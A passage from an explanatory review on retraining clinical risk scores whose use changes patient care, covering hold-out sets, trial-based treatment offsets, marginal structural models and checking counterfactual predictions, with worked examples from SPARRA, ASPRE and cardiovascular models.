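Changes in the cutoff can even help researchers measure the score's accuracy. A patient with a 12% risk might get treatment while the cutoff is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, so researchers can compare similar patients from before and after the change. A hospital using this method has to keep a record of all its old formulas and cutoffs.

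The researchers tested the method on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease, each with 3,000 patients. Besides the referral programme described earlier, they tried four others:

| What changed over time | Outcome | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for a cholesterol drug | Change in total cholesterol | −2.0 mg/dL | −1.7 mg/dL |
| Cutoff, adjusted to reach a target benefit | Change in total cholesterol | −3.0 mg/dL | −2.7 mg/dL |
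| Score, through recalibration | Cardiovascular events | 13.2 points | 9.0 points |
| Score, through removal of race and gender | Cardiovascular events | 12.8 points | 9.0 points |

The estimates were less accurate when the score itself changed, the case that matters most for retraining. Both were more than 40% too high, although the true effect lay well within their margins of error. These figures come from single runs. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives, including reweighting.

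Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues warn that frequent updates can fit the score to random noise, and that one patient's outcome may then noticeably change the scores of later patients. They recommend waiting before the first update, limiting how often the score is updated, and keeping each new version close to the last. The method also fails if staff can push a patient's score over the cutoff, for instance by repeating a blood pressure reading until it is high enough.

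An estimate from this design could supply the treatment effect for Ansari and colleagues' correction, but it applies to patients near the cutoff, while the correction requires the average effect among everyone treated. If treatment lowers risk by 10 points in patients who score just above 30% but by 25 points in those who score 60%, using the smaller figure for everyone would undercount the prevented events, and some of the score's success would still look like drift.

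## Withholding the score from some patients

While the old score is in use, a health service can choose some patients, called a hold-out set, for whom it will not calculate the score. Analysts then fit the next score to those patients alone. Each correction in the last section needs either an estimate of how much treatment helped or a record of why doctors gave it, but this method needs neither. Liley and colleagues suggested it briefly in 2020. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) worked out the theory in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, the published version of their earlier preprint. The drawback is that the patients held out lose any benefit the score would have given them.

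### How a hold-out set works

1. Towards the end of an epoch, analysts choose patients at random. Choosing them late keeps their records close in time to the patients who will get the next score.
2. The health service records these patients' covariates as usual but calculates no score. Their doctors can offer any treatment and rely on their own judgement.
3. Everyone else gets the old score.
4. Once the outcomes are in, analysts fit the new score to the hold-out patients only.
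5. The new score replaces the old one for everyone except the next hold-out set.

In machine learning, a "hold-out set" usually means records that analysts keep back to test a finished model. Here, analysts withhold the score from the patients in the hold-out set and fit the model to those patients' data.

Doctors of hold-out patients see no score for them, so no score influences the relation between covariates and outcomes in these patients' records, just as in records from before any score existed. The hold-out records are also recent, so a new score fitted to them reflects drift and estimates the risk patients would face now if their doctors had no score.

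For drug D, suppose the analysts hold out 200 of the 1,000 patients each year. No doctor stops the drug in those 200, and 80 of them are admitted, so the new score is 40%. Of the other 800, 192 (24%) are admitted.

| Emergency admissions | Keep the old score | Naive refit | Refit to 200 held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with the first score | 240 | 240 | 272 |
| Year with the next score | 240 | 400 | 272 |

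Using a hold-out set leads to 32 extra admissions a year but prevents the jump to 400. Keeping the old score is better still, but only because nothing in this example changes over time.

A smaller hold-out set would withhold the score from fewer patients, but the resulting risk estimate would be less reliable. With 20 patients instead of 200, there is a one-in-four chance that six or fewer would be admitted. The new score would then be 30% or lower, and doctors would stop acting on it.

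Analysts can't avoid withholding the score from some patients by using scored patients whom doctors left untreated, because the doctors had reasons for not treating them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do accept the patients of doctors who never use the score as a natural hold-out set. This works if those patients are typical and their doctors treat them as other doctors would without a score.

### Comparing the strategies

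Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare four strategies: refitting to a hold-out set, never updating, naive retraining, and any other method that leaves some lasting error in the score. As a benchmark, they add an "oracle", which can fit each score to patients under usual care without withholding a score from anyone.

They measure each strategy by its excess events, meaning those that a perfectly accurate score would have prevented. They assume that

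excess events per patient = c × average of (score − risk without the score)²

where c is a constant. With N patients a year, never updating costs at least some fixed multiple of N, because drift leaves an error that more patients do not shrink.

Naive retraining fails because an accurate score makes the next refit inaccurate. For drug D, an accurate score cuts admissions by 16 percentage points, so the next score is off by 0.16, a squared error of about 0.026. If the current score is inaccurate, the refit may be closer to the truth, but patients are already being harmed by the current score's errors. The proof takes epochs in pairs and shows that each pair has a positive minimum loss per patient, however large the population, so total loss grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N.

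With hold-out sets, the yearly cost has three main parts. If analysts hold out n patients at each update and update every d years, these are roughly proportional to:

- n/d, for the patients who go without a score
- N/n, for the error from fitting the score to only n patients
- N × d, for drift between updates

Setting the hold-out set's size, n, to N^(1/3) and the time between updates, d, to N^(−1/3) makes all three costs proportional to N^(2/3). If the population, N, grows eightfold, the hold-out set doubles, updates come twice as often, and the total cost grows fourfold, so the cost per patient halves.

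That result requires ever more frequent updates. If the interval is fixed, the third part grows in proportion to N, as the cost of the other strategies does, but hold-out sets can still cost less. For a short enough fixed interval and a large enough population, they cost almost exactly as much as the oracle, while the other strategies cost some multiple of that. This result is more relevant to a score like SPARRA, whose analysts must wait a year to see whether a patient is admitted.

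The researchers also simulated 200,000 patients at each of 50 time points, with updates after every ten time points and doctors intervening on the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk. Costs rose slowly if the score was never updated and sharply if it was naively retrained. Holding out 100,000 or 200,000 patients just before each update kept costs low, apart from a spike while those patients had no score.

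### Could a cleverer method do without the hold-out set?

The theorem about "any other method" is close to true by definition, because a method with a lasting error will have a lasting cost. The real claim is that every method without a hold-out set has a lasting error. As an earlier section explained, an admission rate of 24% is compatible with many true risks. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and show that the true risks remain unknown even if analysts know c and how much good a perfect score would do. Those facts add only one equation:

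c × average squared error = benefit of a perfect score − benefit achieved

Suppose two groups of equal size both have a score of 40%, and 24% of each group have the event. The analysts know that c is 1 and that a perfect score would lower the average risk by 17 points. True risks of 50% in the first group and 30% in the second fit the equation, since the average squared error is 0.01 and the benefit achieved is 16 points. But the equation fits equally well if the two risks are swapped, so the analysts can't tell which group's risk has risen.

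Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that the true risk might be recoverable with records of treatment, but they doubt that hospitals can record everything a doctor does because of a score. Their case against causal modelling, the main alternative to a hold-out set, therefore rests more on the limits of medical records than on mathematics.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

The assumption about squared error matters most. It implies that no score can do better than the true risk, although the false scores of 0% and 100% in an earlier example prevented more events than the stable score. It also implies that every error does harm, but if drug D's true risk drifted down to 35%, never updating the score would do none, because 35% and 40% are both above the doctors' cutoff.

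Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that most of their results still hold if the cost is only required to lie between two curves that rise with the error. This condition covers many kinds of response but not a strict cutoff, because the lower curve rules out errors with zero cost.

The other assumptions are easier to check against a real score:

- **Drift happens, and happens gradually.** Without drift, analysts should leave the score alone, as the table for drug D showed. After a sudden change such as a pandemic, every existing score may fail at once, although a new hold-out set would help analysts recover.
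- **The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n.** This is typical of simple models. If the model has the wrong form, its error stops falling at some point, and the cost of hold-out sets also grows in proportion to N.
- **A perfect score would prevent events.** If doctors ignore the score, or have nothing useful to offer, there is no reason to withhold it or to keep it.
- **The score affects only the patients who have one.** The theory leaves out any effect on how doctors treat everybody else.

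### How many patients to hold out

To choose a size, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add up the cost over one cycle of N patients:

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score fitted to data from n people. The cost can be just the chance of the event, or it can include the price of treatment. The score improves as n rises, so k₂(n) falls.

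The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n)(N − n)

The left side is what one more patient loses by being in the hold-out set, and the right side is what everyone else gains from a slightly better score. When n is small, the gain is larger than the loss, so holding out more people is worthwhile, but when n is close to N, few people are left to benefit.

The held-out group has exactly one best size if four conditions hold: the care of held-out patients does not depend on how many there are, more data always improves the score, each extra patient improves it by less than the last, and a score fitted to very few people is worse than none. The best size is always larger than the size at which the score only matches doctors working without it.

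In the simplest case, k₂(n) is a/n, where a is a constant, and the cost includes only excess events. The best size for the hold-out set is then √(aN/k₁), so a population four times as large needs a hold-out set only twice as large. The hold-out set therefore takes up a larger share of a small population. If the best size for 400,000 patients is 12,000, or 3%, the best size for 4,000 patients is 1,200, or 30%.

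Estimating k₂(n) is the hard part because it involves scores that nobody has used. The researchers suggest fitting scores to samples of different sizes from existing data, measuring their errors, and converting each error into a cost. One of their two methods models the cost as a power law, an⁻ᵇ + c. The other, called emulation, fits a flexible curve and repeatedly tests the sizes most likely to improve on the best one so far.

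In simulations, the power-law method was more precise than emulation when its assumption was true. When the true curve had a hump, the power-law method gave a size that fell between two good ones and was far from the best. The researchers advise using both methods if in doubt, and trusting emulation if they disagree. They also advise erring on the large side, because results can get much worse when the hold-out set is too small.

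### The pre-eclampsia example

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to ASPRE, the score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia. They imagine a population of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year, and a score that is refitted every five years, so N is about 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they consider most at risk, whether they judge risk by the score or by clinical guidelines.

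The researchers did not have the data behind ASPRE, so they simulated women who resembled those in the published studies. The results changed slightly between the 2023 preprint and the version the journal accepted:

| | Best hold-out size | 90% interval | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, preprint | 10,271 | 8,103 to 12,438 | 8,172 |
| Power law, accepted version | 12,684 | 10,811 to 14,556 | 8,177 |
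| Emulation, both versions | 13,313 | none comparable | 8,164 |

The published abstract recommends a hold-out set of "around 10,000" women, and the text recommends around 12,000. That is roughly 3% of the pregnancies in five years, or two months of pregnancies. The risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.35% for women in the hold-out set and 2.03% for women with a score, so withholding the score from 12,684 women would lead to about 41 extra cases.

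These figures are less certain than they look because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues gave inconsistent values for the risk without a score. The preprint gives both 2.35% and 2.2%, and the accepted version gives both 2.35% and 2%, although the results use 2.35%.

Both versions also contain a mistake about aspirin. The text states that aspirin leaves 63% of the original risk, but the formula multiplies the risk of treated women by 0.37, as if aspirin left only 37%. If the text is right, a rough recalculation from the published figures lowers the best size to about 10,000 and raises the expected cases to about 8,900.

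A less visible problem is that the risks for the two groups of women come from studies with different rates of pre-eclampsia, 2.7% for the group without a score and 2.5% for the group with one. Using 2.5% for both would lower the estimated risk in the hold-out set from 2.35% to about 2.15%. The number of extra cases from having no score would then fall from 41 to about 15, and the best size for the hold-out set would rise to 20,000 or more.

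The exact size of the hold-out set makes little difference to the number of cases in this example. On the published figures, holding out 20,000 women instead of 12,684 would add only about ten cases to a total of more than 8,000. The example therefore supports a hold-out set of somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000. The researchers did not calculate the number of cases after a naive refit of ASPRE, so the example does not show how many cases a hold-out set would prevent compared with naive retraining.

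### What can spoil a hold-out set

Doctors may learn from the scores they see and apply the lesson to patients without scores. Suppose that GPs who have seen many high scores for patients on drug D begin taking half of the held-out patients off it too. Then 30% of the held-out patients will be admitted, and the new score will be 30%, which is not above the doctors' cutoff.

If GPs keep stopping the drug without a prompt, their practice has changed for good, and the new score should reflect that. But if they stop it only because they keep seeing high scores, the habit will fade once the scores drop, and the new score will be too low.

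One solution is to withhold the score from whole practices, so that no doctor treats patients with and without scores at the same time. This does not help if the doctors in those practices used the score until recently and still remember what they learned from it.

Repeated scores cause a similar difficulty. A doctor usually decides about aspirin once per pregnancy, so withholding the ASPRE score at that point withholds it for the whole pregnancy. But SPARRA produces new scores every month. If a patient scored 60 in March and the April score is withheld, the GP will still know the March score, and any extra care that began in March will continue. Patients in a SPARRA hold-out set would probably have to go without scores for some time before analysts started counting their admissions.

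The health service also has to keep collecting every covariate for people whose score it will not calculate. For ASPRE, this means taking measurements at the early scan, and a doctor who notices a worrying result may act on it without the score. That is harmless if doctors would have seen the same result before ASPRE existed, but if clinics take the measurement only for ASPRE, the hold-out set no longer represents care without the score.

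If the hospital also uses a score for a related condition, that score will still affect the hold-out patients' outcomes. A new score trained on those outcomes will be accurate only as long as the other one stays in use.

### Is it fair to the patients held out?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that the method looks ethically doubtful, but they argue that refusing to consider it can be worse. A hold-out set confines the harm to the people in it, whereas every alternative spreads the error over all patients. On this view, giving every patient a score now makes the score less accurate for future patients.

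The argument for withholding the score is strongest when each person's risk of harm is small. In the pre-eclampsia example, about one woman in 300 would have pre-eclampsia because she had no score. For drug D, the figure is one patient in six, and few people would accept that for a better formula.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine the problem from a British perspective in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Aslett and Liley worked on both papers, but this one is more cautious. It compares SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' scores every 15 minutes. SPARRA predicts emergency admission within a year, which is rarely an immediate danger, and the score is a small part of what a GP considers, so withholding it would probably do little harm. Because sepsis can kill within hours, Chislett and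 colleagues conclude that withholding the sepsis score would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, even if patients agreed.

Hold-out sets tend to be most useful where they are hardest to defend, because the more a patient is harmed by having no score, the more everyone is harmed by a bad one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if it is intolerable for even one patient to go without a score, a health service has to make do with a less accurate score.

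The argument about spreading error is also weaker in other situations. If there is little drift, keeping the old score harms nobody. If the hospital has good records of a simple treatment, analysts may be able to correct for its effect without withholding the score. In a small population, the hold-out set may have to include a third of the patients, so the harm would not be confined to a few. Lower total harm also does not by itself justify the harm to the patients held out. Most women in an ASPRE hold-out set would finish their pregnancies before the better score was ready, while many people held out from SPARRA would benefit from it later.

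### Consent and selection

British researchers do not always need patients' consent to train a score on their records, and doctors do not need it to use one. Withholding a score that might help is different, and Chislett and colleagues think that it may require consent. But asking for consent would change who takes part. They consider three ways to choose the patients:

| | Consent | Effect on the new score | Main objection |
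|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals at random | No | Least bias | Patients of the same doctor get different information |
| Practices or areas at random | No | Biased if the chosen places are unusual | Care depends on where a patient lives |
| Volunteers | Yes | Probably biased, because volunteers are untypical | The score may be worse for groups who rarely volunteer |

Random selection is also the fairest way to share the burden, since it does not systematically pick people of one sex or ethnic group. If patients volunteered instead, someone from a group that rarely takes part might feel pressured to join so that the next score works for people like them.

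Patients in a hold-out set keep the right to accept or refuse any treatment, and their doctors can offer everything that other doctors offer, but they lose the information the score would have given. A patient who doesn't know about the hold-out set may reasonably assume that the doctor has looked at every available score, so keeping the set secret is hard to reconcile with honest, shared decisions. Chislett and colleagues warn that hold-out sets without consent could damage trust in the health service, and they want patients and clinicians to help plan them.

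### How it differs from a randomized trial

The usual justification for a trial's control group does not apply to a hold-out set, even though the two are similar. Doctors can ethically leave treatment to chance when they are in equipoise, meaning that they are unsure which option is better. They are not unsure about an established score. The health service has reason to update the score only if it helps patients, and in that case the hold-out patients are worse off without it.

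A hold-out set also differs from a trial in its purpose. A trial compares a new treatment with a fairly steady standard of care and ends when researchers have their answer. A hold-out set is meant to stop existing care from getting worse as the score drifts, so the health service needs a new one at every update.

A trial of the score and a hold-out set can overlap when a score is first introduced. Nobody knows then whether the score helps, so there is equipoise. A randomly chosen group without the score could show whether it prevents events and also supply records unaffected by it for the first refit. Chislett and colleagues mention a trial in Wales that introduced an emergency admission risk score to GP practices in stages, in random order. The trial was designed to measure the score's effect, but the practices still waiting for the score were in effect a temporary hold-out set.

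Chislett and colleagues describe hold-out sets as "not yet standard". Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues urge developers to plan for updates before a score goes into use. SPARRA's developers had not been able to do this and, without a hold-out set, proposed showing GPs the higher of the old and new scores.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, two of whom led the SPARRA work, now consider it acceptable to use the higher of the old and new scores for a single update only. If every update does this, a patient's score can never fall. If better treatment cut a patient's true risk from 40% to 20%, the score would stay at 40% through every later update, and GPs would keep giving that patient care that someone else needed more.

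## Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A hold-out set keeps the old score away from some patients. Another remedy allows every patient to have a score but changes what the new score predicts. Instead of a single risk, it predicts a patient's risk with a named treatment and the risk without it, which statisticians call prediction under intervention. This can help because a score may change how many patients get a treatment without changing how a patient fares with or without it.

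Nurse visits cut the heart failure patients' risk of admission from 45% to 25%. Suppose that a group of practices has 400 such patients a year and, for now, that the GPs choose whom to visit at random:

| | No score | First score in use |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions among patients who get visits | 25 of 100 (25%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| Admissions among patients who get none | 135 of 300 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
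| Admissions among all patients | 160 of 400 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

A naive refit estimates only the risk in the bottom row, so its estimate drops from 40% to 30%. A score that estimates the two risks separately would give 25% and 45% in either year. GPs could also use it to see how much the visits help, which they can't see from a single risk.

Real GPs don't choose at random, and most of the difficulty comes from that.

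### Why treatment can't be an ordinary covariate

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show what goes wrong with the obvious approach, which is to add treatment to the regression as another covariate and calculate each patient's risk twice, with treatment set to "yes" and then to "no". They fitted models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to UK patient records, using a sample of 4 million people to develop and test them. Their example is Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes, a body mass index of 30 and a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg.

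The ordinary model puts Jane's risk at 17.68% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.32% if she doesn't. If she took this as advice, she would avoid drugs that trials have shown to work. The probable reason, which Sperrin and colleagues gave in 2019, is that doctors tend to treat the patients who seem to be at highest risk.

The same thing happened in PREDICT, a New Zealand model built from the records of over 400,000 people. In 2024, van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and got a five-year risk of 11% with blood pressure drugs and 8% without. They suspect that many people on the drugs had a history of high blood pressure that the model left out. Fitting the model only to people not taking the drugs would not help, because it would describe the same healthier group and still give this woman a risk of about 8%.

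Some developers make the opposite restriction and include only treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models using only patients who had received ECMO, the life support described earlier. Eleven of the studies were intended to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO, but their models contain no information about what happens to patients who don't receive it.

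Adding covariates to a model can increase bias. In a study of more than 17 million UK adults, current smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The model included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it was partly comparing smokers with non-smokers who had similar lung disease. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers in France almost left smokers out of shielding measures because of this result.

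Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* why a good prediction model does not protect against such mistakes. To estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a blood clot, analysts should include tumour size, because it affects both the choice of treatment and the risk, but leave out platelet count, because chemotherapy acts partly through it. If they only want to predict clots, they keep whichever covariates improve the predictions.

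### Taking the treatment effect from trials

One solution is to stop the software from estimating the treatment effect at all. Analysts take the effect from trials and enter it as an offset, a term whose coefficient they fix in advance. In Jane's case the model has the form

log(hazard) = log(baseline hazard) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … − 0.3246 × A(t)

The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet had an event go on to have one. A(t) is 1 while a person is taking blood pressure drugs and 0 otherwise, so a person who starts the drugs in the third year counts as untreated until then and as treated afterwards. The software estimates the b's from the records but keeps the −0.3246 fixed, a value Sperrin and colleagues derived from a published overview of reviews. Since e^−0.3246 is about 0.72, the drugs cut the hazard in the model by 28%, regardless of what is in the records.

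This treatment offset model puts Jane's ten-year risk at 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without. The difference comes entirely from the treatment effect imposed on the model. Without the drugs, she has an 82.75% chance of avoiding an event for ten years. Raising 0.8275 to the power of 0.723, the imposed effect, gives a chance of 0.872 with the drugs, which is a risk of 12.8%.

A fixed effect also protects the next version of a score. Suppose analysts know from a trial that nurse visits lower the risk of admission by 20 percentage points. In the year when GPs had the first score, 30% of patients were admitted and three in four had visits, so the risk without visits is 30 + 0.75 × 20, or 45%. The year before, 40% were admitted and one in four had visits, which gives 40 + 0.25 × 20, also 45%. If the analysts wrongly thought that visits lowered the risk by 15 points, they would get 41% and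 44%. The error grows as the score prompts more visits, but 41% is much closer to the truth than the 30% from a naive refit.

In this simple calculation, it doesn't matter which patients the GPs chose, as long as visits help everyone equally. That is an advantage over methods that compare treated patients with untreated ones. But the result is less exact for hazards, and Sperrin and colleagues still list the absence of unmeasured confounding as one of the model's requirements.

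The model also needs the hazard ratio among people with the same covariates, but most trials publish an average across the whole trial. The two usually differ, even if the drug works equally well for everyone. Sperrin and colleagues had to use the average, and they entered it as an exact number, so their predictions don't reflect any uncertainty about it.

Another problem appears if Jane starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The offset model now puts her risk at 11.05% with the drugs and 14.96% without them. Her risk without treatment seems to have fallen because she took the treatment. The model has counted the benefit twice, once through the offset and once through her lower blood pressure.

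Sperrin and colleagues correct this by using the last reading from before treatment. Jane's two risks are then the same at both visits, 13.01% and 17.54%. But this reading was missing for 37% of the women and 34% of the men who were already taking the drugs when the study began, so the researchers had to estimate it.

### Choosing the target quantity

"Risk without treatment" is ambiguous when a patient might start treatment next month. In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues distinguished four target quantities, meaning four things that a model might set out to estimate. They illustrated them with 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. These are the ten-year figures for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis:

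| Target quantity | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, with or without a transplant | 43% |
| Composite | Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| While untreated | Death before any transplant | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Death if no patient ever had a transplant | 59% to 62% |

The model used only age and type of dialysis, so its figures are only illustrative. But a patient who took 34% as the risk of dying without a transplant would badly underestimate that risk. The figure is low partly because many patients receive a transplant before they would have died.

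Only the hypothetical risk suits a score that will guide treatment and then need retraining. The other three risks depend on how often patients receive transplants, so they would change if a score changed the transplant rate, even if the disease and the operation stayed the same.

The hypothetical risk is also the hardest to estimate, and its range in the table comes from four ways of estimating it. Analysts can stop following patients when they receive a transplant, or keep following them and model the transplant's effect. In either case, they can adjust only for what doctors knew at the start or also for how patients' health changed later.

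### Treatment that starts after the prediction

*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2017) addresses the case in which patients start treatment during follow-up. Excluding these patients is not a good solution, because those who remain tend to be the ones whose health did not worsen. Adjusting for later test results doesn't solve the problem either, because those results include part of the treatment's benefit and aren't available at the time of prediction.

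A marginal structural model uses the later results to weight the patients, then leaves them out of the formula. Suppose 1,000 people have the same cholesterol at their first visit. A year later it has risen in half of them. Doctors prescribe a statin to 80% of those people and to 20% of the rest. Without a statin, 30% of people whose cholesterol has risen would have a heart attack, as would 10% of the others, so the true untreated risk at the first visit is 20%. Each person's weight is

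weight = P(treatment received | first-visit covariates) / P(treatment received | first-visit and later covariates)

Half of the 1,000 get no statin, so the top of the fraction is 0.5 for every untreated person. The bottom is 0.2 if the person's cholesterol rose and 0.8 if it didn't.

| Untreated people | Number | Heart attacks | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
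| Cholesterol rose | 100 | 30 | 2.5 | 250 | 75 |
| Cholesterol did not rise | 400 | 40 | 0.625 | 250 | 25 |
| Total | 500 | 70 (14%) | | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The weights restore the half-and-half mix of the original group, and the estimate rises from 14% to the correct 20%. With more visits, analysts calculate a ratio for each one, taking earlier treatment into account, and multiply the ratios together. They then fit an ordinary logistic regression to the weighted records:

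log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₀ + c₀a₀ + c₁a₁

Here x₀ is the first-visit covariate, and a₀ and a₁ indicate whether the person was on treatment at the first visit and later. Setting both to 0 gives the risk if the person never starts treatment, and setting both to 1 gives the risk with continuous treatment.

Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 10,000 patients. In one scenario, half of the patients were on treatment at each of two time points, and doctors treated those at higher risk more often. The researchers then asked how many patients each model would place above a 40% untreated risk:

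| Model | Patients above 40% |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Fitted only to patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as a covariate | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

These figures are for a treatment that lowers risk without changing the covariate. A clinic that treated everyone with a predicted risk above 40% would reach only about half of the intended patients with either of the middle two models, and a tenth of them with the model that ignores treatment. In a simulated randomized trial, including treatment at the start worked as well as the marginal structural model, because treatment was assigned by chance and there was little to correct.

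The simulation made the method's task easier because the records contained every reason for treatment, and there was only one treatment and one later time point. The researchers acknowledge that using a score is itself an intervention, and that analysts might need another model to track how it changes care.

### The assumptions once doctors use the score

Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions behind any estimate of the hypothetical risk:

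- **No unmeasured confounding.** The records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- **Positivity.** Among patients of every kind, some receive the treatment and some don't.
- **Consistency.** The treatment is well defined, so a patient who goes without it in the records fares as the same patient would in the situation the score describes.

Using a score to guide treatment tends to make confounding easier to handle but positivity harder to satisfy. If doctors follow the score strictly, analysts know why each patient was treated, but a strict cutoff leaves no untreated patients above it. This is the same gap that makes reweighting fail in accuracy tests. If doctors often depart from the score, the gap closes, but the records may not contain their reasons.

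In the cholesterol example, suppose a score now flags the 500 people whose cholesterol has risen, and doctors give statins to 95% of them. The untreated risk for all 500 must then be estimated from the 25 who don't get statins. If the true risk is 30%, we would expect seven or eight of the 25 to have a heart attack, but by chance it could easily be five or ten, which would give an estimate of 20% or 40%. If doctors treat all 500, regression software may still produce an estimate of their untreated risk, but it will have extrapolated from people at lower risk.

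A trial-based offset can fill this gap if the trial included similar patients. A hold-out set would not help much if doctors treated everyone in it at high risk anyway. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that analysts may have to predict over a shorter period. If every patient of a certain kind starts treatment within a year, analysts can estimate a one-year untreated risk from the records, but not a ten-year one.

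When a retrained score drops a predictor that the old score used, such as kidney disease, analysts still need to include that predictor in the weights because, through the old score, it influenced who got treatment.

Consistency can fail because a high score often prompts more than the named treatment. GPs who see a high score but arrange no nurse visits might still phone the patient more often. If the calls cut the risk from 45% to 40%, the retrained score will put the risk without visits at 40%, which is too low for patients whose GPs stop calling. Some of the bias of naive retraining thus returns through care other than the named treatment. Lifestyle advice is even harder to handle because, as Sperrin and colleagues point out, it is unclear what its absence would mean or how to measure it.

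### Recording the changes, or fixing them in advance

Liley and colleagues suggest two related remedies, both based on finding out how doctors changed the covariates. One is to measure the covariates again after doctors intervene. Analysts need each patient's values from before and after the intervention, the score the doctor saw, and the outcome. Comparing the two sets of covariates shows how doctors respond to the score, and comparing the later set with the outcomes shows how risk depends on the covariates.

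Repeated measurement would also help separate drift from the effect of the score. If the admission rate among patients still on drug D in February falls from 40% to 35%, the drug may have become less dangerous. A fall among everyone who was on D in January could instead mean that more of them had stopped taking it. But GPs don't recall every patient a month later for new measurements. Sperrin and colleagues note that sicker patients get measured more often, so the repeat values would come from an unusually sick group.

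The other remedy is to specify the intervention in advance. The health service keeps the score's formula fixed and writes a rule for how doctors should change each covariate in response to it. Analysts can then calculate the February values from the January ones without measuring anything twice. At the end of the year they:

1. fit the outcomes to the calculated February values, which gives an up-to-date estimate of risk;
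2. use that estimate to choose the rule that would prevent the most events next year within the budget.

This approach needs less clinical data, but it requires doctors to follow the treatment rule much more closely. Suppose the rule is to stop drug D in all 1,000 patients, but doctors stop it in only 800. Analysts who assumed that everyone had stopped would find 240 admissions and estimate the risk of admission off the drug at 24%, when it is really 20%. They therefore need records of whether doctors followed the rule and of what each intervention cost.

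If every doctor follows the advice to stop D, no patients are left on it, and the records can't be used to tell whether it is still dangerous. Stopping D in a random four-fifths of patients would solve this, but it would leave 200 people on a drug that their doctors believe is harmful. Neither remedy deals with latent covariates, which Liley and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### Checking predictions that nobody can observe

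Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so only one of the two predictions can be compared with an outcome. In their paper on *ipeval*, a software package for checking such predictions, van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven show how an ordinary test can pick the wrong model. They simulated patients whose doctors mostly treated the sickest, then fitted a naive model that ignored how sick patients were and a causal model that used weights to adjust for it.

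| | Naive model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in the records as they stand | 0.764 | 0.739 |
| Observed events ÷ predicted, records as they stand | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Observed ÷ predicted if nobody had treatment | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Observed ÷ predicted if everybody had treatment | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The naive model does best on the ordinary test because treatment is a useful sign that a patient is sick. But it predicts a higher risk with treatment than without, so a doctor who relied on it would treat nobody. A team that chose its next score by accuracy on the ordinary test would therefore choose this harmful model. The last two rows come from weighting the test records to imitate a population in which nobody, or everybody, was treated.

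The first version of the package handled a single treatment decision. In a later development version, van Egeraat and colleagues added support for treatment plans with a series of decisions, which suits drugs that patients take for years.

The weighting method of Keogh and van Geloven is harder to use on real records than on simulated ones. When Sperrin and colleagues applied it to one of their cardiovascular models, the model looked miscalibrated. But a few patients had such large weights that the millions of records were only as informative as a much smaller sample. The treatment effects estimated under the same assumptions also came out reversed. Because the method failed on these data, its result is weak evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

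The main test showed good calibration, but it assumed the same treatment effects as the models. Making those effects larger or smaller in the test hardly changed the results for the whole population. This is limited reassurance, because fewer than one person in ten was taking blood pressure drugs at the start.

Randomized trials offer a fairer test of the difference between the two risks. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) demonstrates such a test with data from GUSTO, a trial of heart attack treatments, by building a model from patients outside the US and testing it on a sample of US patients. The observed benefit was larger than predicted, with an average error of about 3.6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. This kind of test doesn't check the risks themselves, so a model could predict the benefit correctly while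 overestimating both risks.

Trial volunteers may also differ from the patients a score is meant for. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* therefore combines a trial with a database of routine care. The database must share the trial's entry criteria, treatments and outcome measures.

*Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* comes closest to retraining. The researchers used a causal model of prostate cancer records to simulate patients who never received treatment. They tested an existing type of prediction model on these simulated patients and updated it to fit them. Such an update would keep the effect of treatment out of the new score if the causal model were right. But the simulated patients come from the original records, so the researchers decline to call the test an external validation. Their margins of error also leave out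 uncertainty about the causal model.

### Is care too varied and too poorly recorded?

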